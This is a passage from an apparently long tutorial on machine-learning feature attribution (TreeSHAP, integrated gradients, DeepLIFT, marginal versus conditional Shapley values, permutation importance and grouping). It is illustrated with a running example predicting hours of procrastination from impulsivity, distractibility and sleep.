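The original version, called path-dependent, needs no background sample. It follows a person down the tree, taking their own branch at each split on a revealed attribute. At a split on a hidden attribute, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of people in the training data who went that way.

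Suppose a tree predicts 14 hours for people who are above average in both impulsivity and distractibility, and 8 hours for everyone else. With a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of people with above-average impulsivity also have above-average distractibility. The tree can split on impulsivity first and then split the impulsive group on distractibility, or the reverse. Both trees make the same prediction for every possible person, and by symmetry both first splits gain the same amount. The table shows how each tree explains the prediction of 14 hours for Anna.

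| | Path-dependent, impulsivity at the top | Path-dependent, distractibility at the top | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing revealed | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Impulsivity revealed | 12.8 | 11 | 11 |
| Distractibility revealed | 11 | 12.8 | 11 |
| Both revealed | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Attribution to impulsivity** | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| **Attribution to distractibility** | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

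The path-dependent version gives three times as much credit to whichever trait is at the top of the tree. If impulsivity is at the top, then when it is revealed, the method fills in distractibility from the impulsive group only, which accounts for the correlation. When only distractibility is revealed, the method fills in impulsivity from the whole sample, which ignores the correlation. How the path-dependent version mixes marginal and conditional attribution therefore depends on the tree's layout.

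Filom and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built a similar pair of trees with almost equal impurity after the first split, so that training could easily produce either. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different attribute first in each tree for at least 27% of cases. They also proved that a larger training set does not generally bring path-dependent results closer to either marginal or conditional attributions.

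The interventional version computes marginal attributions from a background sample. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the algorithm, which follows Anna and one background person, such as Ben, down the tree together. If both would take the same branch, the algorithm follows it; otherwise, it explores both branches and records which attributes come from Anna and which from Ben. At each leaf, it uses the Shapley weights to add part of the prediction to the attributes that came from Anna and subtract part from those that came from Ben. It then averages the results over the background sample. The result depends only on the model's predictions, so the two trees above get the same explanation. This version is safer when attributes are correlated, but researchers have to report whom they used as the background. If a paper says only "TreeSHAP", readers cannot tell which calculation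 it used.

### Gradients and saturation

A neural network's prediction changes smoothly or along connected straight lines, rather than in jumps as a tree's does. Its gradient is the slope of the prediction with respect to each attribute, meaning how many hours the prediction would change per unit of the attribute if that attribute changed very slightly. Networks already compute slopes during training, so obtaining the gradient takes little compute.

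Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the person's own value:

attribution of attribute i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For a weighted sum, this is the weight times the value. The small network from earlier had learned a false interaction, 10 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 + 2·x1·x2. At Anna's scores, the slope is 4 for each trait and −1 for sleep, and multiplying these slopes by her scores gives attributions of 4, 4 and 1. They add up to 9, although the network predicts only 7 hours more for her than for an average person. The interaction makes the slopes steeper at Anna's scores than between the average person's scores and hers, so the attribution for each trait includes the whole interaction effect.

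A worse failure occurs when a curve levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model predicts hours of lost work from x, the number of glasses of wine someone has drunk. The prediction equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives the wine a score of 0, even though the prediction would have been 0 instead of 1 without the wine. The attribute has already had its full effect, so a small further change does nothing, which researchers call saturation.

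Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, solves this by collecting slopes along the way. It starts at a baseline b, which is an input chosen for comparison, and moves in a straight line to the person x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α·(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and α is the fraction of the line covered so far. In the wine example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the prediction. For Anna, starting from the average person, the average slope is 3 for each trait and −1 for sleep. The attributions are 3, 3 and 1, the same as her Shapley values.

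The attributions always add up to the difference between the two predictions. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it doesn't match the difference.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a prediction equals the smaller of two attributes, and a person has scores of 1 and 3. The first attribute is always the smaller one on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so integrated gradients give it the full credit of 1. Shapley values give each attribute 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the two methods' answers as somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples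 to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### DeepLIFT and connection weights

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares a person with a baseline but avoids the integral. It runs the network on both and calculates how much each unit's value differs. It then divides each unit's difference in output by its difference in input, and multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers.

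The wine function is a network with one unit, max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The weights from the wine to the unit and from the unit to the prediction are both −1, so the result is 2 · (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 1. This matches integrated gradients and takes a single backward pass.

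This basic rule also gives all the credit to the attribute with the lower score in the example with scores of 1 and 3. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives results closer to Shapley values.

Like path-dependent TreeSHAP, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two models that make identical predictions for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a pair of networks, and it happens because ratios of differences do not combine across layers as true slopes do. Two training runs that learn the same rule could therefore produce different explanations.

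The connection-weights method is the simplest, and ignores the data altogether. For a network with one hidden layer, the score of attribute i is

CW_i = Σ (weight from attribute i to unit h) · (weight from unit h to the output)

where the sum runs over the hidden units. In the wine example it is (−1) · (−1) = 1. This gives the right direction, but the score is the same for someone who has drunk nothing and someone who has drunk two glasses. The method also takes no account of whether a unit is ever active. If a network contains the unit max(0, x − 100), no drinker will ever activate it, yet its weights count in full. Contributions through different units can cancel in the sum even if they matter for different people. Finally, the weights depend on the unit of measurement: recording sleep in minutes instead of hours divides its weight by 60 without changing any prediction.

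### Choosing the baseline person

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image, but data about people have no equivalent. Many programs use zero for every attribute. This represents the average person if the researcher has standardised the attributes, but otherwise it may not describe any real person. Suppose people sleep 7 hours on average, and a network that receives the raw hours predicts one hour less procrastination for each extra hour of sleep. Anna sleeps 6 hours. Compared with average sleep, her sleep adds 1 hour of procrastination. Compared with a baseline of zero, it removes 6 hours, so her short sleep appears to make her more diligent. Both calculations are correct, but only the first comparison is useful.

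Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested such choices on simulated tabular data, where they knew each attribute's true effect. Without standardisation, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable, especially for curved effects. Using each attribute's average as the baseline largely fixed both problems. With standardised data, attributions from most methods that compare a person with a baseline closely tracked the true effects, but those from plain gradients did not.

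The ranking of methods changed when the task was only to tell the 10 attributes that mattered from 10 that did not. Plain gradients did well, even with limited training data, because a slope near zero everywhere is a good sign that an attribute is irrelevant. Methods with a single average baseline did worse, partly because someone with an average value on an important attribute gets an attribution near zero. Averaging over many baselines helped. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT results in this way, and expected gradients averages integrated gradients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this averaging lets DeepSHAP approximate Shapley values. The simulated attributes in Koenen and Wright's study were uncorrelated and did not interact, so the good results may not carry over to typical questionnaire data.

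For a study of people, a background of real participants is usually better. As with SHAP, those participants should be chosen to suit the question.

### People who do not exist

The straight line that integrated gradients follow can pass through attribute values that no person can have, even when both ends describe real people. Suppose x1 and x2 record whether someone lives alone and whether they work from home, each as 0 or 1. One network predicts x1·x2 extra hours, and another predicts x1·x2². Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, their predictions are the same for every real person. They differ only when x2 is between 0 and 1, as it is along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients along this line divide the extra hour equally in the first network, but give x1 a third and x2 two thirds in the second. No data could show which network is right, because each attribute can only be 0 or 1.

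Koenen and Wright found that plain gradients often had the wrong sign for yes-or-no attributes, which they explain by the network's odd behaviour around 0 and 1.

Marginal Shapley values avoid these halfway points but use other unrealistic combinations of attributes. Comparing Anna with someone who scores −2 on both impulsivity and distractibility requires the prediction for a person with Anna's impulsivity of 1 and the other person's distractibility of −2. With a correlation of 0.8, only about two people in a million have scores that far apart. The straight line used by integrated gradients passes through points where the two scores are equal, and people with such scores are common. Integrated gradients therefore use less realistic cases than marginal Shapley values when attributes are categories, but more realistic ones when scales are strongly correlated.

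### Why the sizes cannot be set side by side

Impurity importance measures how much an attribute helped the trees fit the training data. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy on a given set of people depends on the attribute. TreeSHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT measure how far the attribute moves a prediction from a baseline, and plain gradients measure how far the prediction would move if the attribute changed slightly. A higher score on one of these measures does not always mean a higher score on another. The table gives three scores for Anna's population, using the true formula for the first two.

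| Score | Impulsivity | Sleep | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute attribution (hours) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Permutation importance (squared hours) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Gain from a first split at the average (squared hours) | 8.2 | 0.6 | 13 |

The permutation ratio is larger because squaring the errors magnifies differences. The split ratio is larger still because impulsivity also acts as a proxy for distractibility when used alone.

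Researchers often try to make scores comparable by converting them to shares that add up to 1. *A Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Hypertension Incidence* does this with SHAP scores from five types of model. Age has a share of 27% in the random forest, 23% in the neural network and 19% in XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. The paper concludes that the forest relies more on age than XGBoost does, but this does not follow, because a share also depends on the other attributes. In Anna's population, impulsivity has 1.6 of the 4 hours of total importance, or 40%. If another model added a fourth attribute with an importance of 1 hour, impulsivity's share would fall to 32% although its effect had not changed. The table in the hypertension study does show that age came first in all five models, and that copper had a much larger share in XGBoost (15%) than in the network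 (5%).

The scale of the prediction also matters when the outcome is yes or no. Explanations of boosted trees are often in log-odds, while those of forests and networks may be in probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 5% to only 12.5%.

Comparing ranks instead of sizes avoids the problem of units, but the scores still measure different things. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied several attribution methods to one neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median correlation between methods across four tasks was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and argue that it comes mainly from different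 baselines rather than from some methods being better than others.

When a study changes both the model and the scoring method, either one could explain a difference in feature rankings. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational-Wave Glitches* (2026), which classifies disturbances in a physics detector, compared network attributions with TreeSHAP scores from XGBoost. The best-matching network had a median rank correlation of 0.72 with XGBoost, but part of the disagreement may come from the different scoring methods. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) used SHAP for every model. The rank correlation between two boosted ensembles was 0.58 in one setting and 0.83 in another, while a neural network's correlations with them were only 0.18 to 0.24. Because the scoring method was the same, the lower correlations point to a real difference between the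 models.

Importance rankings from different models agree much more readily when a few attributes dominate. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, simulated 1,500 cases in which two of ten independent attributes largely determined the outcome. Those two ranked highest in all three models, although the decision tree was less accurate (89%) than XGBoost (94%) and the neural network (96%).

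Simulations can also show which model's scores are closer to the truth. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared two tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables, with the average of three boosted-tree programs. The networks were clearly better at identifying attributes that are individually related to the outcome, especially with 50 attributes. For importance given the other attributes and for Shapley importance, many of the differences were close to zero. Models that predicted better did not always give more accurate importance scores.

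A researcher can compare a forest with a network by computing permutation importance for both, using the same held-out people and the same measure of error. A score of 8 then means the same increase in error in either model. The sizes of SHAP scores are also comparable if both models predict on the same scale and the researcher uses the same marginal version of SHAP, background data and people for both. Impurity importance applies only to trees and connection weights only to networks, so neither can be used to compare the two models.

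## How correlated attributes share the credit

When attributes are correlated, two sound methods can divide the same prediction differently. Suppose that a model trained on Anna's population has learned the rule

10 + 4·x1 − x3

Like the earlier rule with a weight of 3.6, it leaves out distractibility and uses impulsivity as a proxy for it. It predicts 15 hours for Anna, 5 more than the average. Marginal attribution gives 4 of these 5 hours to her impulsivity, none to her distractibility and 1 to her short sleep. Conditional attribution gives them 2.4, 1.6 and 1 hours respectively.

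### Where the two answers come from

Marginal attribution fills in hidden scores from the whole population. In a weighted sum, only the average of these scores matters, and here it is 0 for every attribute. Revealing Anna's impulsivity therefore always adds 4 hours, revealing her distractibility adds nothing, and revealing her sleep adds 1.

Conditional attribution fills in a hidden score with scores from people who resemble Anna on the revealed attributes. If two standardised attributes follow the bell curve, people who score x on one have an average of (correlation · x) on the other. People with Anna's distractibility of 1 therefore have an average impulsivity of 0.8, and the model's average prediction for them is 10 + 4·0.8 = 13.2 hours.

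| Traits revealed | Marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 10 |
| impulsivity | 14 | 14 |
| distractibility | 10 | 13.2 |
| both | 14 | 14 |

Sleep is uncorrelated with both traits, so revealing it adds 1 hour to every row. In the conditional column, impulsivity is credited with 4 hours if it is revealed before distractibility and 0.8 if after, which averages 2.4. Distractibility is credited with 3.2 hours if it is revealed first and nothing if second, which averages 1.6.

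Conditional attributions can look odd for people whose scores do not follow the usual pattern. For example, a person might have a distractibility of 1 but be average in impulsivity and sleep. The model predicts the average of 10 hours for this person, and marginal attribution gives every attribute 0. Conditional attribution gives distractibility 1.6 hours and impulsivity −1.6, because people this distractible are usually more impulsive than average.

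Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare marginal and conditional attribution in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal attribution gave body mass index no importance. Conditional attribution gave it some, and the importance of the other attributes fell.

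The literature often calls marginal attributions "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones, which is valid if the attributes are independent. Many guides therefore warn that SHAP assumes independence. Marginal attributions describe how a model responds to its inputs even when the attributes are correlated. The assumption matters when a reader interprets them as conditional attributions.

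### The dispute over which is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the best case for marginal attribution. They distinguish a person's actual traits from the numbers entered into the model. Whatever influence the traits have on each other, only the entered numbers cause the model's output, and entering a different impulsivity score does not change the entered distractibility score. To find the effect of one input, a researcher should therefore set it and leave the others with their ordinary distribution. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no attributes always agree and the model copies the first. Conditional attribution gives the second attribute half of the credit, although the model never uses it.

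Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and that a rejected loan applicant needs marginal attributions. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's attributes by both methods, and replaced up to ten values with the attribute's average, following each ranking in order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. This result follows from the arithmetic, because replacing a value in a weighted sum with its average removes exactly its marginal attribution. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness. They scored both methods against the weight times the distance from the average, which is what marginal attribution computes for a linear model.

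One argument for conditional attribution is that its results depend less on which model training happened to find. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn about people rather than about one particular model, because many models can predict almost equally well. For Anna, marginal attribution gives the two traits 4 and 0 hours under the proxy rule but 2 and 2 under the true formula. Conditional attribution gives them 2.4 and 1.6 under the proxy rule and 2 and 2 under the true formula.

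Chen and colleagues tested this idea on gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated attributes and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attribution found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. But when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated attributes, marginal attribution did about equally well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

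Conditional attribution can also reveal proxies for a sensitive attribute. If a lender removes the attribute but the model reconstructs it from others, marginal attribution gives the removed attribute no credit, while conditional attribution can give it some. Chen and colleagues note, however, that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* rejects both choices as general solutions. Conditional shares depend on which attributes the researcher includes. If Anna's table also contained an exact copy of the impulsivity scale, the conditional shares would change even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

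| Conditional attribution for Anna | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 2.4 | 1.47 |
| Copy of impulsivity | – | 1.47 |
| Distractibility | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Sleep | 1 | 1 |

The two impulsivity scales together now receive 2.93 hours instead of 2.4, and distractibility loses a third of its credit. One proposed remedy uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which attributes can be revealed. If impulsivity causes distractibility, only orders that reveal impulsivity first are allowed, so impulsivity receives 4 hours and distractibility 0. If the causation runs the other way, impulsivity receives 0.8 hours and distractibility 3.2. The paper describes this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

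The paper objects to marginal attribution because it uses unrealistic combinations of scores. The model has learned little about these combinations, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation. The paper cites researchers who made explanations look fair by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates.

The choice between marginal and conditional values was still disputed in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts the position of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued for conditional values in risk management because marginal ones can be implausibly large for highly correlated attributes. It also mentions a compromise that computes marginal values using only realistic combinations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls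 the choice controversial, but wrongly lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional (marginal) version.

Marginal attribution better describes how a particular model uses Anna's scores, while conditional attribution is closer to how informative each score is about her predicted hours, given the others. Neither shows what would happen if she became less impulsive. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that one explanation covers both the model and the relations among attributes. A simple version of this is to compare Anna's two sets of attributions, which shows that the correlation moves 1.6 hours from impulsivity to distractibility.

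### Too few people like Anna

Conditional attribution requires the average prediction among people who share Anna's revealed scores, for every possible set of revealed attributes. In a sample of 50, about six people have an impulsivity score within a quarter of a standard deviation of hers. On average, fewer than one of them also has a sleep score that close to hers. With ten attributes, most of the sets will usually have nobody to average over.

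Researchers can fill this gap by assuming a shape for the data. If the attributes follow the bell curve, their averages and covariances are enough to calculate every conditional average. This works tolerably for Anna's three attributes. With 50 people, error in the estimated relation between the two traits gives distractibility's share of 1.6 hours a standard error of about 0.17 hours. But the 285 attributes in the alcohol-lapse study would require estimating 40,470 correlations. The calculation also inverts the matrix of covariances among the revealed attributes, which is impossible with the raw sample estimates once there are as many revealed attributes as people. Furthermore, yes-or-no answers and lopsided questionnaire scores do not follow the bell curve.

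Another approach takes a weighted average over the participants, with more weight for those who resemble Anna. Janzing and colleagues used a version in which someone one standard deviation away on a single revealed attribute gets less than 1% of the weight of an exact match. Such narrow weighting leaves few people to average over, while wider weighting includes people who are not much like Anna and pulls the result towards the marginal one. The team notes that these estimates can be good with few attributes, but that the task is hard without knowing the distribution.

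Stronger correlation also makes the calculation noisier. Chen and colleagues estimated conditional attributions from a sample of the possible coalitions, and the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose. Marginal attribution avoids this estimation, which is one reason most software uses it.

### Shuffling creates people who do not exist

Like marginal attribution, permutation importance has the weakness of relying on the model's predictions for unrealistic combinations of attributes. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values across the data creates records of pregnant men, and the model's predictions for those records affect the importance score.

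In Anna's population, 0.16% of people have impulsivity and distractibility scores more than two standard deviations apart. Shuffling either trait raises this to 16%. A sample of 50 would usually contain no such person before the shuffle and about eight afterwards.

A decision tree still has to make a prediction for these people. Suppose someone has an impulsivity of 2 and a distractibility of −2, for whom the true formula gives 10 hours. The training data contain nobody similar. If the tree splits on impulsivity, this person falls into a leaf with people who are high on both traits and put off about 17 hours. If it splits on distractibility, the leaf holds people who are low on both and put off about 3. Either way, the prediction is about 7 hours off. Predicting for cases outside the range of the training data is called extrapolation.

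Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on simulated data with ten attributes and 2,000 cases. Five attributes had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an attribute with a weight of 1.2. With the same shuffling method, linear regressions ranked all the attributes correctly. Correlation therefore distorted the ranking only in the flexible models, which can behave unexpectedly where they have no data.

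Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases in which only the first of two correlated attributes mattered. For combinations of values unlike those in the data, the forests' predictions depended on both attributes, so the useless one gained importance. Neural networks trained on similar data had a different problem, which was that their predictions for such combinations varied much more from one network to the next than their predictions for realistic cases.

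Small samples made the inflation worse. In a further test with 100 to 5,000 cases, even weak correlations raised an attribute's rank when there were few cases. This effect disappeared with more cases, but strongly correlated attributes still ranked too high at 5,000.

A later master's thesis in psychology, Ableidinger's *Permutation Feature Importance for Correlated Variables* (2025), simulated two attributes and an outcome and varied all the correlations between them. When the attributes were uncorrelated, permutation importance reflected each one's correlation with the outcome. When they were correlated, the importance could be too high or too low, and the size of the error had no clear relation to the strength of the correlation. Ableidinger concludes that researchers should not use the method with correlated attributes.

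### Shuffling only among similar people

Conditional permutation replaces a person's score on one attribute with a score that is plausible given their other scores. For Anna, whose distractibility is 1, the new impulsivity score would come from people with similar distractibility. Their impulsivity averages 0.8 and is mostly between 0.2 and 1.4. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008.

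A third approach is to train a new model without the attribute and measure how much accuracy falls. The table gives the increase in squared error under all three methods, starting from the true formula.

| Attribute | Shuffled among everyone | Shuffled among similar people | Left out, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Distractibility | 8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Sleep | 2 | 2 | 1 |

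Ordinary shuffling gives impulsivity four times the importance of sleep. The other two methods give it less than 1.5 times, because they measure only what impulsivity adds to the other attributes. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model, the values in the second column are about twice those in the third. In their simulations with 200 cases, several such methods produced essentially the same ranking for forests, networks and linear models.

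They also compared methods on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The new forest could presumably use the other weather and calendar attributes to recover most of what temperature had contributed.

Avoiding unrealistic combinations of attributes has two drawbacks. First, the researcher has to know how the attributes are related, which again requires enough similar people. If 50 participants are split into five equal groups by distractibility, each group has only ten impulsivity scores to shuffle, and people within a group still differ in distractibility. Second, a strong attribute can look weak if it overlaps with another. Two identical attributes would both score zero, even if they were the only ones that predicted the behaviour.

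Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial importance methods that shuffle without restriction. One of their alternatives uses knockoffs, synthetic stand-ins that imitate an attribute's correlations with the other attributes but carry no additional information about the outcome. The methods they propose reduced or eliminated extrapolation in theory and in numerical tests.

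### Attributes that help without being related to the outcome

A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another attribute. Suppose that a questionnaire measures impulsivity, but some people tend to agree with any statement and so score too high. The questionnaire score is

q = t + r

where t is the true trait and r is this response style. A second scale, s, measures only the response style, so s = r. Let t and r be independent with a variance of 1 each, and let people put off 10 + 2·t hours. The best rule is then

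10 + 2·q − 2·s

because subtracting s leaves the pure trait. With q alone, the best model accounts for half of the variance in hours. With both scales it accounts for all of it, although the correlation between s and the hours is zero.

David has average impulsivity but agrees with almost everything, so he scores 2 on both scales. The model correctly predicts the average of 10 hours. Marginal attribution gives his questionnaire score +4 hours and his response style −4, while conditional attribution gives them +1 and −1. Someone who reads either explanation as a fact about people could conclude that agreeing with statements protects David from procrastination.

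The problem remains in overall scores. Across the population, the response-style scale has an average absolute marginal attribution of 1.6 hours, compared with 2.3 for the questionnaire. Its permutation importance is half that of the questionnaire, whether the researcher shuffles values among everyone or only among similar people. All of these scores correctly show that the model needs the scale.

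The Haufe transform answers a different question, namely which attributes rise and fall with the model's predictions:

pattern of attribute j = covariance of attribute j with the prediction

The covariance is 2 for the questionnaire and 0 for the response-style scale. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, used the transform on brain scans of 1,858 children. They explain it with a similar example, in which one brain connection contains the outcome minus head movement and another contains only head movement. Adding the two predicts the outcome perfectly, so both have a weight of 1, but the transform gives the head-movement connection a score of 0. In their data, the transformed scores were also more consistent across types of regression model.

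The transform gives impulsivity 4, distractibility 3.2 and sleep −1 for the rule 10 + 4·x1 − x3. Distractibility scores high, although the rule never uses it, because distractible people tend to receive high predictions. For the true formula, the values are 3.6, 3.6 and −1. The transform therefore corrects the mistake of reading a model's weights as relations between attributes and behaviour, but it cannot show which attributes the model uses.

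It also considers one attribute at a time, so it misses attributes that predict the outcome only in combination, like the two coin flips. It gives each attribute one score for the whole sample, so it does not explain David's prediction. For an ordinary linear regression, its values on the training data equal the covariances between the attributes and the recorded outcome, which a researcher could calculate without a model.

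### Do simulations test the explanation or the model?

Psychologists have begun to test how much correlation distorts importance scores. In their handbook, Lavelle-Hill and colleagues simulate how correlated attributes affect different explanation methods, and they list applying these methods to psychological data among the field's unresolved challenges. Henninger and colleagues use simulated examples to show that correlated predictors can alter conclusions about both an attribute's relevance and the shape of its effect. They still consider the methods useful for describing complex relationships if researchers interpret the results critically.

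The largest of these tests is a simulation that Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, reported in June 2026 in *Explainability in machine learning*. It had 50,000 rows and 50 attributes, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise. The attributes were independent in one version, and in the other they had a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, with a few pairs much more strongly correlated. The researchers trained four types of model (linear regression, random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) and ranked the attributes with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one attribute varies. They compared the rankings with the true weights for the top ten attributes, and repeated everything 500 times.

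With independent attributes, the rank agreement was close to 1, its maximum. With correlated attributes, the median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. For ten ranked attributes, an agreement of 0.5 means an attribute is typically about three places from its correct position. In many runs, one of the three most important attributes fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

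These results show that a researcher should not read such a ranking as a list of true causes or weights, even with 50,000 rows. The explanations may still describe the models accurately. Under the proxy rule, an explanation that gives distractibility zero importance is accurate, but it counts as an error when compared with the true weights. With more correlated attributes, a flexible model has more ways to replace one with another without losing much accuracy.

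To separate the two sources of error, a researcher can apply the same importance method to the true formula instead of a trained model. Hooker and Mentch did this mathematically for permutation importance, which shuffles attribute values. They showed that for a linear formula with attributes on the same scale, it ranks the attributes by the size of their weights, however strongly they are correlated. The wrong rankings in their simulations therefore came from the trained forests and networks, especially their predictions for the unrealistic people that shuffling creates. Cickovic and Serafino's linear regressions allow a similar check, because a regression with 50,000 rows should estimate the true weights closely. A drop in agreement for those regressions would suggest a problem with the explanation method or the scoring, while a drop only for the forests and networks would suggest that the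 models contribute as well.

Whether a method counts as correct also depends on the standard used to judge it. Cickovic and Serafino used the true weights, while Ableidinger used each attribute's correlation with the outcome. David's response-style scale has a weight of −2 and a correlation of 0, so a method that ranks it high is correct if judged by the weights but not if judged by the correlations.

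### Grouping attributes

If the data cannot separate the effects of two attributes, a researcher can report their importance together. For Anna, the researcher would reveal impulsivity and distractibility as a pair. Marginal and conditional attribution then agree, because sleep is uncorrelated with the pair. Both give the pair 4 hours and sleep 1 hour, as does the true formula. Adding a copy of the impulsivity scale no longer changes these values, as long as the copy is included in the group.

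Permutation importance also works for groups of attributes. The researcher moves both of a person's trait scores to someone else together, which keeps the pairs realistic. Under the true formula, this raises the squared error by 28.8, compared with 8 for each trait alone. The difference is proportionally larger when the model is retrained without the traits. Leaving out one raises the error by only 1.4, since the other can replace most of it, but leaving out both raises it by 14.4. Hooker and Mentch note that the individual importance scores are not enough to calculate the joint one.

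*Peer Relationships Are a Direct Cause of the Adolescent Mental Health Crisis* applies this method to two large studies of young people. The researchers sorted their predictors into domains in advance and shuffled all the predictors in a domain together, because a predictor's individual importance falls when the model also includes a correlated one. To reduce chance effects, they averaged the scores over ten boosted models trained with different seeds.

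Grouping can also deal with suppressors. If David's questionnaire score and response-style score form one group, their attributions of +4 and −4 add up to 0, which is correct because his impulsivity is average.

Joint scores give less detail than separate ones. A counsellor cannot tell from a joint score of 4 hours whether to work on Anna's impulsivity or her distractibility. Real but opposite effects within a group can also cancel, so a group with a small score may contain two attributes that matter a great deal.

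The ranking of groups also depends on how the researcher forms them. Ten uncorrelated attributes with weights of 0.5 each have a joint permutation importance of 5, more than twice that of sleep, although each scores only 0.5 alone. Splitting them into two equal groups would give each group a score of 2.5. Grouping also leaves the original dispute unresolved when the groups are correlated with each other. In the survey of medical students, for example, attentional impulsivity correlated with insufficient sleep, so even a group of traits would share some credit with sleep.

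Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping but note that with many correlated attributes, defining meaningful groups can itself become a research task. In a sample of 50, two unrelated attributes will have a correlation beyond ±0.28 about one time in 20, so groups based on the sample's correlations may partly reflect chance. Groups based on theory or on earlier, larger studies avoid this problem, and setting them before training prevents researchers from choosing the grouping that gives the most appealing ranking.

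## What a small sample does to importance scores

Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression to 80 people from Anna's population. The model has the right form, a weighted sum of the three attributes, so any error in its importance scores comes from the sample. Anna scores 1 on impulsivity, so the attribution to her impulsivity equals the estimated weight. The true weight is 2 hours, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.75, compared with 0.45 if the attributes were uncorrelated. Depending on which 80 people are sampled, the attribution could plausibly be as low as 0.5 hours or as high as 3.5.

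| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 80 people | Standard error, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impulsivity | 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Weight of distractibility | 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Weight of sleep | −1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the two traits' weights | 0 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the two traits' weights | 4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

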